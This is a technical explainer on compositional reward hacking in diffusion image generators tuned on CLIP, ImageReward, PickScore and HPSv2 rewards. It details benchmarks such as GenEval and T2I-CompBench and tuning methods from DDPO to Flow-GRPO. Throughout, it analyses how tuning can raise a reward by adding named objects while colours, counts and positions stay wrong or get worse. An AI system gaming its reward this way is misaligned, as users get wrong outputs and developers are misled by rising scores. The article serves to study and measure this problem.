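# Compositional reward hacking in diffusion models tuned on CLIP and preference-model rewards

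## Tuning an image generator on a reward, and the errors at issue

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture. After initial training, developers often tune the model to raise a *reward*, a number that a separate scoring model computes from an image and its prompt. The usual scorers are CLIP, a network that measures how well an image and a caption match, and *preference models*, which researchers train on human choices between images. Both are better at detecting whether the things named in a prompt appear in the image than whether each has the right colour, number and position.

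*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving what its designers wanted to measure, or while making it worse. Compositional reward hacking is a suspected form of this in image generators, in which tuning raises the reward by putting more of the objects named in the prompt into the picture, while their colours, numbers and positions stay wrong or get worse.

### From noise to image to score

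A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps. Sampling starts from pure random noise. At each of some tens of steps, a neural network takes in the current noisy image, the step number and an encoding of the prompt, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The sampler subtracts part of that estimate and passes the cleaner image to the next step. A different draw of starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. To train the network, developers add a known amount of noise to captioned images and minimise the squared error

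$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise they added, $z_t$ the noisy image at step $t$, $\tau(y)$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate.

Nothing in this objective refers to vases or their colour, and the resulting model (the *base model*) often drops parts of a prompt. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) found in *GenEval* that when a prompt named two objects, Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew both in only 36% of images.

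In reward tuning, the developer generates images from a batch of prompts, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights so that higher-scoring images become more likely, then repeats the process with new images from the adjusted model. Tuning methods differ mainly in how they compute the adjustment. No person reviews the images during tuning, and there is no correct image to compare them with. The score is the only feedback, so two images with the same score count the same, however else they differ.

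### How the scorers work

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a single vector. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the web, pushing the vectors of true pairs towards the same direction and those of mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric for image captions. With $\mathbf{v}$ for the image vector and $\mathbf{c}$ for the text vector,

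$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}) = 2.5\cdot\max(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\,0).$$

The factor 2.5 is used to stretch the scale, because the observed cosines generally ran from about zero to 0.4. It doesn't change which of two images scores higher, so one can read CLIPScore as the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

Hessel and colleagues also checked whether the metric catches wrong captions. They scored pairs of captions for the same photograph, one true and one with a single noun phrase swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. However, this only tests whether the metric can detect which objects are present. CLIP does far worse when both captions contain the same words and differ only in how those words are paired.

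Preference models start from a network of the same general sort and add human judgements. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built theirs on BLIP, another network pretrained on images and text. ImageReward extracts features from the image and the prompt, combines them by cross-attention (which relates individual parts of the text to individual parts of the image), and feeds the result to an MLP, a small stack of plain neural-network layers that outputs one number. Trained annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 user-written prompts, which gave 136,892 comparisons. For a prompt $T$, a preferred image $x_i$ and a rejected image $x_j$, training minimises

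$$-\log\sigma\big(f(T,x_i)-f(T,x_j)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ maps the difference to a probability. The loss falls as the preferred image pulls ahead.

PickScore keeps CLIP's two-vector design and scores an image by multiplying the inner product of the two vectors by a learned constant. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the encoders of a large version of CLIP so that a softmax over the scores of two images matched a user's choice between them. They collected the choices through a web application in which people typed their own prompts, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The training set contains 583,747 examples from 4,375 users.

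HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP. Its dataset holds 798,090 choices, 645,090 of them for training. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors to make and check the choices, as described in *Human Preference Score v2*. They took the prompts from photo captions and from user prompts that ChatGPT had rewritten to remove style words like "artstation".

All three learn from one overall verdict per comparison, so composition affects the score only as far as it swayed the people choosing. Xu and colleagues deliberately limited that influence in their instructions. They told annotators that a good image matches its text, and listed a wrong number of girls as an error. But they also said that for most tasks fidelity (realistic, well-formed objects) and harmlessness matter more than the match with the text, unless one image matches clearly better and is only slightly worse on the other criteria.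 Kirstain and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in PickScore, which often favoured the prettier image when compared with plain CLIP, sometimes even if that image was less faithful to the prompt.

This makes the term "hacking" slightly ambiguous. A tuned model that produces more attractive pictures with the colours swapped has failed at what CLIPScore was designed to measure, but it may have done roughly what a preference model's annotators asked for. With either reward, a user who specified the colours in the prompt gets the wrong picture.

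### Four ways to get a red book and a yellow vase wrong

For the prompt "a red book and a yellow vase", an image of only a red book fails on *object presence*, which requires every named object to appear. An image of a yellow book beside a red vase passes on presence but fails on *attribute binding*, which requires each attribute to appear on the object it describes in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues call this exchange of colours "swapping", and call it "leakage" when a colour appears on the background instead. An image of a red book and three yellow vases has a *counting* error, because the prompt specifies one vase. For the prompt "a red book to the left of a yellow vase", an image with the book on the right has a *spatial relation* error.

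The swapped image shows why tuning might fix missing objects without fixing the other errors. "A red book and a yellow vase" and "a yellow book and a red vase" contain the same words. A *bag-of-words reward*, one that depends on which words an image depicts and hardly on how they relate, gives the correct image and the swapped image nearly the same score, but gives the picture with no vase a lower one. Tuning on such a reward therefore strongly pushes the generator to add the vase but barely pushes it to get the colours the right way round.

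The main question is whether tuning on CLIP or preference rewards improves object presence while leaving binding, counting and spatial errors unchanged, or makes those errors more frequent. A related question is whether two common restraints on tuning protect composition or just slow all changes equally. A *KL penalty* is a term in the training objective that grows as the tuned model's distribution of images moves away from the base model's. *Early stopping* means ending training, or choosing a checkpoint, before the images deteriorate.

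### Telling "unchanged" from "worse"

A single binding score cannot distinguish binding errors from missing objects, because an image with a missing vase also fails the binding test. The useful measure is *accuracy given presence*, the share of images with the right binding, count or layout among those in which all named objects appear.

Suppose a base model draws both the book and the vase half the time, and gets the colours right in 40% of those images. Its binding score is 20%. Tuning raises presence to 80%. If accuracy given presence stays at 40%, the binding score rises to 32%, even though the model is no better at assigning colours. If accuracy given presence drops to 25%, the binding score is still 20%, so a results table shows no change in binding even though the model has become worse at assigning colours.

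Accuracy given presence can fall after tuning even when the model does no worse on any prompt. For example, the base model might always draw both objects on an easy half of the prompts, with 60% correct colours, and never draw both on the hard half. After tuning, the model draws both objects on every prompt, and the colours are still correct 60% of the time on the easy half but only 20% of the time on the hard half. Accuracy given presence has then fallen from 60% to 40%. Showing that tuning did damage therefore requires comparing the two models prompt by prompt, or at least on prompts where the base model already drew every object.

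### GenEval

GenEval is the easiest benchmark for papers on reward tuning to use for this, because it measures each type of error separately. Ghosh and colleagues wrote 553 prompts from templates in six categories and generated four images for each. The table shows their templates filled in with the book and the vase, and the scores they report for Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model that Xu and colleagues tuned on ImageReward.

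| Category | Prompts | Example | Check beyond presence | SD v1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a vase | none | 0.98 |
| Two object | 99 | a photo of a book and a vase | none | 0.36 |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three vases | number of detected vases | 0.35 |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a yellow vase | colour of the vase | 0.73 |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a book left of a vase | centres of the two boxes | 0.01 |
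| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red book and a yellow vase | colour of each object | 0.07 |

The pipeline begins with Mask2Former, an object detector trained on photographs of 80 everyday classes. It outputs a box and an outline for every object it detects with a confidence above 0.3. The threshold for counting is 0.9, because the detector tends to output surplus boxes when similar objects are close together. If the book or the vase is missing, the image fails at this step. For position, the software compares the centres of the boxes and requires them to be apart by more than a tenth of the boxes' combined width or height. For colour, it crops the image to one object, paints everything outside the outline grey, and uses CLIP to classify the object as one of ten colours. An image passes only if every element is right. The software records the reason for each failure, so anyone can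 compute accuracy given presence from the raw output alone.

The published scores allow a rough version of this comparison. Between Stable Diffusion v2.1 and the later SD-XL, the two-object score rose from 0.51 to 0.74 and the binding score from 0.17 to 0.23. Dividing binding by two-object gives 0.33 and 0.31, so the whole gain in binding could come from including both objects more often. These ratios are only approximate because the two categories use different prompts. IF-XL, which has a larger text encoder, has the same two-object score as SD-XL but scores higher on binding (0.35 against 0.23) and counting (0.66 against 0.39). Their average CLIPScores are 36.5 and 36.7 out of 100, so a CLIP reward would barely have distinguished the two models.

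Cropping the image to a single object removes most of the problem with using CLIP to classify colours in a test of models tuned on CLIP. When Ghosh and colleagues gave CLIP the whole image, its colour labels on binding prompts agreed with human annotators no better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.01 (1 is perfect agreement). With the crop and the grey background, kappa rose to 0.49, compared with 0.65 between human annotators. The detector's box determines which object is being labelled, so CLIP can't confuse its colour with another object's. However, tuning on the same CLIP model could still teach the generator textures that CLIP labels "red" and people do not, and GenEval would then count them as red.

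CLIPScore with a tuned threshold reached a kappa of 0.47 on the same binding task, close to the full pipeline's, but it may not be able to tell swapped colours from correct ones. A third of the images in the study were real photographs retrieved from the web, and these scored 0.00 on binding and only 0.22 on two objects. A scorer could therefore agree with annotators quite often just by marking down images with a missing object.

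Outside the counting category, extra copies of an object don't lower the score, so three red books and two yellow vases pass as "a red book and a yellow vase". If tuning leads a model to fill the frame with vases, only the 80 counting prompts, out of 553, can reveal it. Stable Diffusion v1.4 also scores close to zero on two categories before tuning, with seven per cent on binding (about 28 images out of 400) and one per cent on position (about four). Tuning can hardly lower that position score, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that tuning did no harm.

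The pipeline agreed with annotators on 83% of 1,200 images, compared with 88% agreement between two annotators. Its known failures include objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and simple artistic renderings such as clip art, which differ from the photographs the detector was trained on. If a preference reward pushes a model towards illustration, GenEval scores could therefore fall even if composition doesn't change.

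### T2I-CompBench

The other common benchmark is T2I-CompBench. Its extended version, *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), has eight sub-categories, each with 1,000 prompts (300 for testing) and an assigned metric. The researchers also had crowd workers rate images and computed Kendall's $\tau$ between each metric and the ratings, which is 1 when two rankings coincide and 0 when they are unrelated.

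| Sub-category | Metric | $\tau$ with people | $\tau$ of CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding | BLIP-VQA | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Shape binding | BLIP-VQA | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Texture binding | BLIP-VQA | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 2D spatial | UniDet | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 3D spatial | UniDet with depth | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Numeracy | UniDet | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Non-spatial relations | CLIPScore | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Complex prompts | average of the three | 0.28 | 0.07 |

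BLIP-VQA is a version of BLIP that answers questions about images. The benchmark splits the running prompt into two questions, "a red book?" and "a yellow vase?", and multiplies the probabilities of "yes". Using the whole prompt as one question lowers $\tau$ for colour from 0.63 to 0.46. The product also falls when the vase is missing, so this score too mixes presence with binding.

UniDet is an object detector that draws a box around each object it finds. A book counts as left of a vase if the centre of its box is further left, the two centres are further apart horizontally than vertically, and the boxes barely overlap. For "in front of" and "behind", a depth estimator supplies each object's depth.

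The numeracy score needs the most caution. For a prompt that names $n$ kinds of object, an image scores $1/(2n)$ for each kind that appears and another $1/(2n)$ for each kind that appears in the right number. If the prompt is "one book and three vases", an image with one book and no vases scores 0.5. An image with one book and one vase scores 0.75, although the number of vases is still wrong. Because half the credit is for presence alone, a reward that doesn't improve counting can still raise the numeracy score substantially.

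CLIPScore itself grades the non-spatial relations, such as holding or looking at something. When a developer has tuned a model on CLIPScore, a better result in that column only confirms that the tuning raised its own reward. The same goes, diluted, for the complex prompts, where CLIPScore is a third of the average. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4V, a multimodal language model, tracks people much better on non-spatial relations, with a $\tau$ of 0.48. (The low figure for CLIPScore may partly reflect how easy the category is: workers rated even Stable Diffusion v1.4 at 0.97 out of 1.)

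ImageReward and BLIP-VQA also overlap, though less visibly, because both derive from BLIP, in different sizes and with different further training. A model tuned on ImageReward might learn to exploit quirks that BLIP-VQA shares. To address this kind of risk in their own tuning method, Huang and colleagues ran a second version whose rewards came from models other than the benchmark's metrics.

### Drift between the score and human judgement

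GenEval's agreement with people has also declined as image models improved. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,226 human annotations of GenEval images from eight models. For Stable Diffusion v2.1, the automatic score was 44.8 and the human score was 42.5. The figures were 69.6 and 77.0 for SD 3.5-large, 62.9 and 73.1 for Flux.1-dev, and 75.4 and 93.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a gap of 17.7 points. *EPIC* (2026) reports a smaller check with a similar result, in which GPT-5.5 judged as correct 190 of 227 images that GenEval had failed. The check covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many wrong images GenEval passes.

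The drift hardly matters for experiments on early Stable Diffusion models, but for those on SD 3.5 or Flux the error is larger than many of the improvements that papers report. Comparing one model before and after tuning cancels part of this error, but only if the detector works as well on the tuned images as on the originals. That may not hold, because tuning on a preference reward changes how images look.

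The replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). Its metric, Soft-TIFA, asks Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, one question per atom and averages the probabilities it assigns to the correct answers. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms the image gets right. The geometric mean is a proxy for whether the image matches the whole prompt, because one low probability lowers it sharply.

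The new prompts also show that later models still make the errors at issue. In Kamath and colleagues' human ratings, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts did best of the eight models, but it got only 35.8% of whole prompts right, compared with 85.3% of atoms. It drew the named objects 99% of the time and placed them correctly relative to each other 60% of the time.

A judge can become an optimization target once developers tune against it, which is a reason to score with a second judge from a different model family. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B as its two judges. It also estimates that generating only one image per prompt adds noise of about 1.3 points on SD3.5-M and 2.4 on FLUX.2-klein. A two-point change in a single-image evaluation may therefore be noise, which averaging four images per prompt would halve.

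## How DDPO, DPOK, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp train the model

Five methods from 2023 use the score of a finished image to update a diffusion model, which generates each image in about fifty small denoising steps. DDPO and DPOK use a *policy gradient*. They sample images, score them, and make the denoising steps that led to above-average images more likely, using only the scorer's output. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp use *reward backpropagation*. They differentiate the score with respect to the image and carry that derivative back through one or more denoising steps to the network's weights.

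### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning adjusts a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. For language models, the usual algorithms need the probability that the model assigned to its whole output. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a diffusion model, because it is an integral over every noisy path that could have led to the finished image. Xu and colleagues concluded that the language-model approach fails for diffusion models.

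One workaround, reward-weighted regression, trains the model on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss and gives more weight to images with a higher reward. That loss only bounds the likelihood, so the procedure maximises the reward very approximately. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) independently introduced a better method that uses the probabilities of single denoising steps, which have an exact formula, instead of the probability of the whole image.

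To do so they described denoising as a *Markov decision process*, the standard formal model of a sequence of decisions. Write $z_T$ for the initial noise, $z_0$ for the finished image and $y$ for the prompt. (In Stable Diffusion each $z$ is a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.) Then

- the state is $(y, t, z_t)$: the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image;
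- the action is the next, slightly cleaner image $z_{t-1}$;
- the policy is the distribution $p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)$ from which the sampler draws it;
- the reward is $r(z_0,y)$ after the last step and zero after every other step.

With the usual samplers each step is Gaussian,

$$p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(z_t,y,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

The network determines the mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds random noise of a fixed size $\sigma_t$.

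The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(z_0,y)]$. The probability of a whole path from noise to image is a product over steps:

$$p_\theta(z_{0:T}\mid y)=p(z_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y).$$

The reward of a given image doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only this probability needs differentiating. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ turns the derivative back into an average over sampled paths, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise doesn't depend on $\theta$ either and drops out, which leaves

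$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(z_0,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\Big].$$

For a Gaussian step, each term of the sum is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\,(\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta)^{\top}(z_{t-1}-\mu_\theta).$$

The difference $z_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$ is the random noise that the sampler added at that step. If the final image has a positive score, the update moves the mean in the direction of that noise. When the method subtracts an average from the scores, below-average images get negative scores, and the update moves the mean the other way.

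The formula contains the reward but not its derivative, so any scorer that returns a number will work, including an object detector with hard thresholds. The formula also multiplies every step by the same number, so when a picture has the right objects in the wrong places, the steps that set the layout receive as much credit as the steps that drew the texture. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) identifies this as one reason good policies are hard to learn from a single final reward.

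### DDPO: ratios, clipping and normalised rewards

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) is the method of Black and colleagues, and it has two variants. DDPO-SF, for "score function", estimates the gradient above from 256 fresh images, makes one update and discards the images. DDPO-IS, for "importance sampling", splits the 256 images into four minibatches and makes an update on each. After the first of these updates the images come from a slightly outdated model $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so the estimator reweights each step by how much more or less likely the current model is to take it:

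$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\;r(z_0,y)\Big].$$

This correction becomes inaccurate when the two models differ too much. DDPO-IS therefore borrows a device from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio and $A$ for the normalised reward, PPO maximises

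$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Once a step with positive $A$ is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, this expression stops rising and the step contributes no further gradient. Black and colleagues needed a clip range of $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, which is very small for reinforcement learning. DPOK uses the same value.

Clipping limits how far the model can move from the version that generated the current batch, but this reference resets with every batch. A run of 50,000 images contains about 195 batches, so the model can still drift far from where it started, and DDPO has no KL penalty to prevent this. For their sample pictures, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate.

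DDPO normalises the reward $r$ to $A=(r-m_y)/s_y$, where $m_y$ and $s_y$ are the running mean and standard deviation it tracks for each prompt $y$. CLIPScore is almost always positive, so without subtracting the mean, training would raise the probability of nearly every sampled image, and learning would depend on small differences between large increases.

Dividing by $s_y$ can turn a small difference in score between correct and incorrect compositions into a strong training signal once larger differences disappear. Suppose a scorer gives 0.26 to pictures without the vase, 0.299 to pictures with the colours swapped and 0.301 to correct ones (the figures are invented). If half the pictures lack the vase and the rest are evenly split between swapped and correct, the mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is about 0.02. A swapped picture then gets a normalised reward of 0.95 and a correct one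 1.05, so DDPO reinforces both almost equally. Once every picture has a vase, with swapped and correct still evenly split, the standard deviation falls to 0.001 and the rewards become −1 and +1, so the training signal depends entirely on the colours.

That works only if nothing else affects the score. If differences in style add a standard deviation of 0.01, the colours shift the score by about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, and tuning will mostly change style.

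A policy gradient also needs the model to produce the desired picture sometimes. Black and colleagues' base model never succeeded on some training prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone probably would not have improved the model, because there was no success to reinforce, so any improvement had to transfer from other prompts. Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 1% on GenEval's position prompts. At that rate, even a perfect scorer would find only two or three images worth reinforcing out of 256.

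### DPOK: a penalty for leaving the base model

DPOK adds a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$, this divergence is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as $p$ puts probability where $q$ has little. The natural thing to penalise is the divergence between the two models' final images for the same prompt, but that requires the probability of a finished image, which is out of reach. Fan and colleagues penalise an upper bound on it instead. Their lemma, with $p_{\text{pre}}$ for the base model, is

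$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_0\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(z_0\mid y)\big)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z_t\mid y)}\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\big)\Big].$$

The proof uses the fact that discarding information can't increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between final images is at most the divergence between whole denoising paths. The product formula turns the log-ratio of a path's probabilities under the two models into a sum over steps. The term for the starting noise cancels because both models start from the same distribution, and averaging the remaining terms gives the right-hand side.

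If both models add noise of the same size, each term on the right reduces to

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta(z_t,y,t)-\mu_{\text{pre}}(z_t,y,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The penalty measures how differently the two networks would denoise the same noisy image. It can overstate the divergence between their final images, because two models that reach the same distribution of images by different denoising paths still incur a penalty. The penalty also has no term for composition, so it applies both to moving a vase to the correct side of a book and to making the whole picture glossier.

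The training objective, which DPOK minimises, is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z_{0:T}\mid y)}[-r(z_0,y)]+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z_t\mid y)}\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\big)\Big],$$

with $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=0.01$ in the main experiments, which tuned a separate model for each prompt. For runs on about a hundred prompts or more, Fan and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.001.

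DPOK doesn't follow the exact gradient of this objective. The weights $\theta$ affect the penalty by changing both how the model denoises a given $z_t$ and which $z_t$ it reaches. DPOK differentiates only the first effect and drops the second to save computation. The dropped term would account for the divergence that an early step causes later. Fan and colleagues report that training works well without it.

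DPOK also partly addresses the problem that every step receives the same credit. A second network learns to predict the final reward from the noisy image $z_t$, and DPOK subtracts this prediction from the reward at each step, so a step's credit depends on how far the final reward exceeds the prediction at that step. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

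### Differentiating the reward instead

Fan and colleagues considered backpropagating through the sampler but decided against it because it needs a lot of memory and may be numerically unstable. Backpropagation is appealing because CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are neural networks, so their scores have derivatives. It uses the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, whereas a policy gradient uses one number per image. It can therefore improve the model without the sampler first producing a better image by chance.

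Backpropagation through fifty denoising steps requires the intermediate results of all fifty. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that this would take about 1 TB of memory for a single image with Stable Diffusion. Two existing techniques reduced this to 15 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction beside it, so that a layer outputs $Wx+BAx$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. This cuts the number of trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and roughly halves the memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when they are needed.

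**ReFL**, the earliest of the three methods, avoids most of the problem by differentiating a single step. Xu and colleagues had used ImageReward to score images predicted partway through sampling. At any step, one can skip the remaining steps and predict the finished image directly from the current noisy one. In a 40-step run, these predictions all scored poorly up to step 15. The scores of good and bad images began to separate after that, and from step 30 they generally distinguished the two.

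ReFL (reward feedback learning) runs the sampler without gradients to a random step between 30 and 40, then takes that one step with gradients. It predicts the finished image from there, scores it and backpropagates. Xu and colleagues found training very unstable when they always used the last step instead of a random one. To limit the reward's influence, ReFL multiplies the reward loss by 0.001 and alternates it with the original denoising loss on 625,000 captioned web images. The denoising loss keeps pulling the model towards ordinary pictures.

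**DRaFT.** Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, always run the sampler to the end and score the final image. Plain DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) backpropagates through all 50 steps, while DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last $K$. The full gradient did much worse, seemingly because gradients explode as they pass through more steps. After 10,000 updates on HPSv2, the model's score rose from 0.270 to 0.303 with $K=50$, 0.343 with $K=10$, 0.350 with $K=5$ and 0.347 with $K=1$. Limiting the size of the gradients helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

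DRaFT-LV ("low variance") improves on the case $K=1$. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, repeats the last denoising step and backpropagates through it. It does this twice per image and adds both gradients to the original one. This takes about 10% more computation, because generating the image already took 50 steps. The model learns about twice as fast, and the HPSv2 score rose to 0.354.

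**AlignProp.** Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that backpropagating through every step fails. Their model broke down within two epochs and then generated the same image for every prompt. But they were wary of a fixed cut-off, because a gradient that never reaches the early steps does not account for their influence. AlignProp therefore draws a new cut-off $K$ for every update, uniformly between 0 and 50. In their comparison on HPSv2 after 100 epochs, random $K$ gave a reward of 3.30, against 3.14 for $K=10$ and 2.91 for $K=1$. These rewards are on a different scale from DRaFT's figures.

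The papers disagree about which steps to train. Xu and colleagues found training only the last step unusable, Clark and colleagues found it close to the best choice, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found it the worst of three. Compute budgets may explain part of this, because an AlignProp update through 25 steps takes far more compute than one through a single step. But Clark and colleagues still got better results with small $K$ when they compared their variants after equal numbers of updates, which should have favoured large $K$.

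### The methods side by side

| Method | Needed from the reward | Steps that receive gradient | Images scored | Built-in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | a number | all 50 | about 50,000 | clipping of each update |
| DPOK | a number | all | 20,000 for one prompt; 50,000 for many | KL penalty, clipping |
| ReFL | a derivative | one, at random from the last 10 of 40 | 64 per update | denoising loss on real images |
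| DRaFT-K, DRaFT-LV | a derivative | the last $K$ of 50; the last one for LV | 8,000 in small runs; 160,000 in large ones | weight decay on the LoRA weights |
| AlignProp | a derivative | the last $K$ of 50, with $K$ random | about 25 times fewer than DDPO | random $K$ |

The figures for DRaFT are batch size times number of updates. DRaFT-LV scores each image three times, once as generated and twice after adding noise.

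The number of scored images is a poor measure of how much a method has optimised the model. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised an aesthetic-quality reward more than 200 times faster than DDPO. An experiment that gives DDPO and DRaFT the same number of images therefore compares a lightly tuned model with a heavily tuned one. If the DRaFT model makes more binding errors, the cause could be the method or the extra optimisation.

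The restraints also differ in which images they use, if any. DPOK compares the tuned model with the base model on images the tuned model generates, while ReFL's second loss uses photographs and artwork from the web. DRaFT's weight decay uses no images and shrinks the LoRA correction towards zero. Since the correction is separate from the original weights, the user can also scale it down after training to get a model between the base and tuned versions.

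### Late gradients and layout

Sampling settles the layout of a picture early and its details late. When Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the LoRA weights in their tuned model for ten steps at a time, they found that early steps mainly contributed content and late steps fine detail. ReFL and the efficient forms of DRaFT compute gradients only for late steps, when the book and the vase are already in place, so the gradients indicate how to raise the score by adjusting details.

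Late-step gradients may therefore change texture and colour more readily than the number or position of objects. If so, two methods could fix different errors even with the same reward.

The closest test is in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind HPSv2. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a reward for mirror symmetry, which depends on the layout of the whole picture, and added CLIPScore to keep the pictures on topic. They measured symmetry as the difference between an image and its mirror image, divided by the spread of the image's pixel values, so lower is more symmetric. After two hours of training each on four GPUs, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp all scored between 0.72 and 0.79, while the group's own method, DRTune, scored 0.06. DRTune trains five evenly spaced steps, including early ones, and blocks the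 gradient from passing through the network's noisy input, which prevents the exploding gradients that Clark and colleagues ran into.

The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. AlignProp also reaches early steps in many of its updates, yet it failed too. It came last on all six other rewards in the comparison, so it may have learned too slowly for the two-hour limit. DRTune's success could be due as much to its stable gradients as to the early steps.

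With one of those other rewards, gradients from late steps were enough to control whether a detector found an object, so they can change more than texture. Wu and colleagues used prompts that ended in "and books" and tuned the model to make an object detector find no books. The detector's average score for books ended at 0.003 or lower with ReFL, 0.005 with DRaFT-10 and 0.10 with DRaFT-LV. The same methods failed on symmetry, which is roughly the pattern one would expect if tuning changes object presence more easily than layout. The evidence is thin, because removing an object may be easier than adding one, and a low score could also come from books that the detector no longer recognises.

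Clark and colleagues provide the main reason to doubt the strong version of the hypothesis. The same network performs every step, so a gradient computed at the last step also changes weights that the early steps use. They took models tuned with late gradients and applied the LoRA weights only in the last $M$ of the 50 sampling steps. The images changed substantially only when $M$ was at least 10 to 20. They also tried applying the tuned weights only at the start, and found that the early steps matter too.

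Late-step tuning therefore changes the layout of a picture, but as a side effect, because the gradient contains no information about whether the new layout raises the score. None of these experiments measured binding, counting or spatial relations, so the hypothesis is untested for composition.

### Flow-GRPO

Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are *flow models*. Their noisy images are a mixture, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$, of the clean image $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 1 down to 0 during sampling. The network outputs a velocity $v_\theta$, its estimate of $\epsilon-z_0$, which the sampler uses to move from noise to image. This process is deterministic once the initial noise is drawn, so DDPO can't compute its gradient, which requires random steps with known probabilities.

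Flow-GRPO, the successor to DDPO for these models, dates from 2025 and puts the randomness back. It replaces the deterministic path with

$$dz_t=\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(z_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is fresh random noise. The expression $z_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise already in the image. Since $t$ is falling, the added term removes some of that noise, just enough to make up for the fresh noise coming in. The distribution of images at each noise level stays the same, and each small step is now Gaussian, so the ratios, the clipping and the KL penalty carry over from DDPO and DPOK.

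The second half of the name stands for group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm from language-model training. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ images with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and image $i$ gets the *advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

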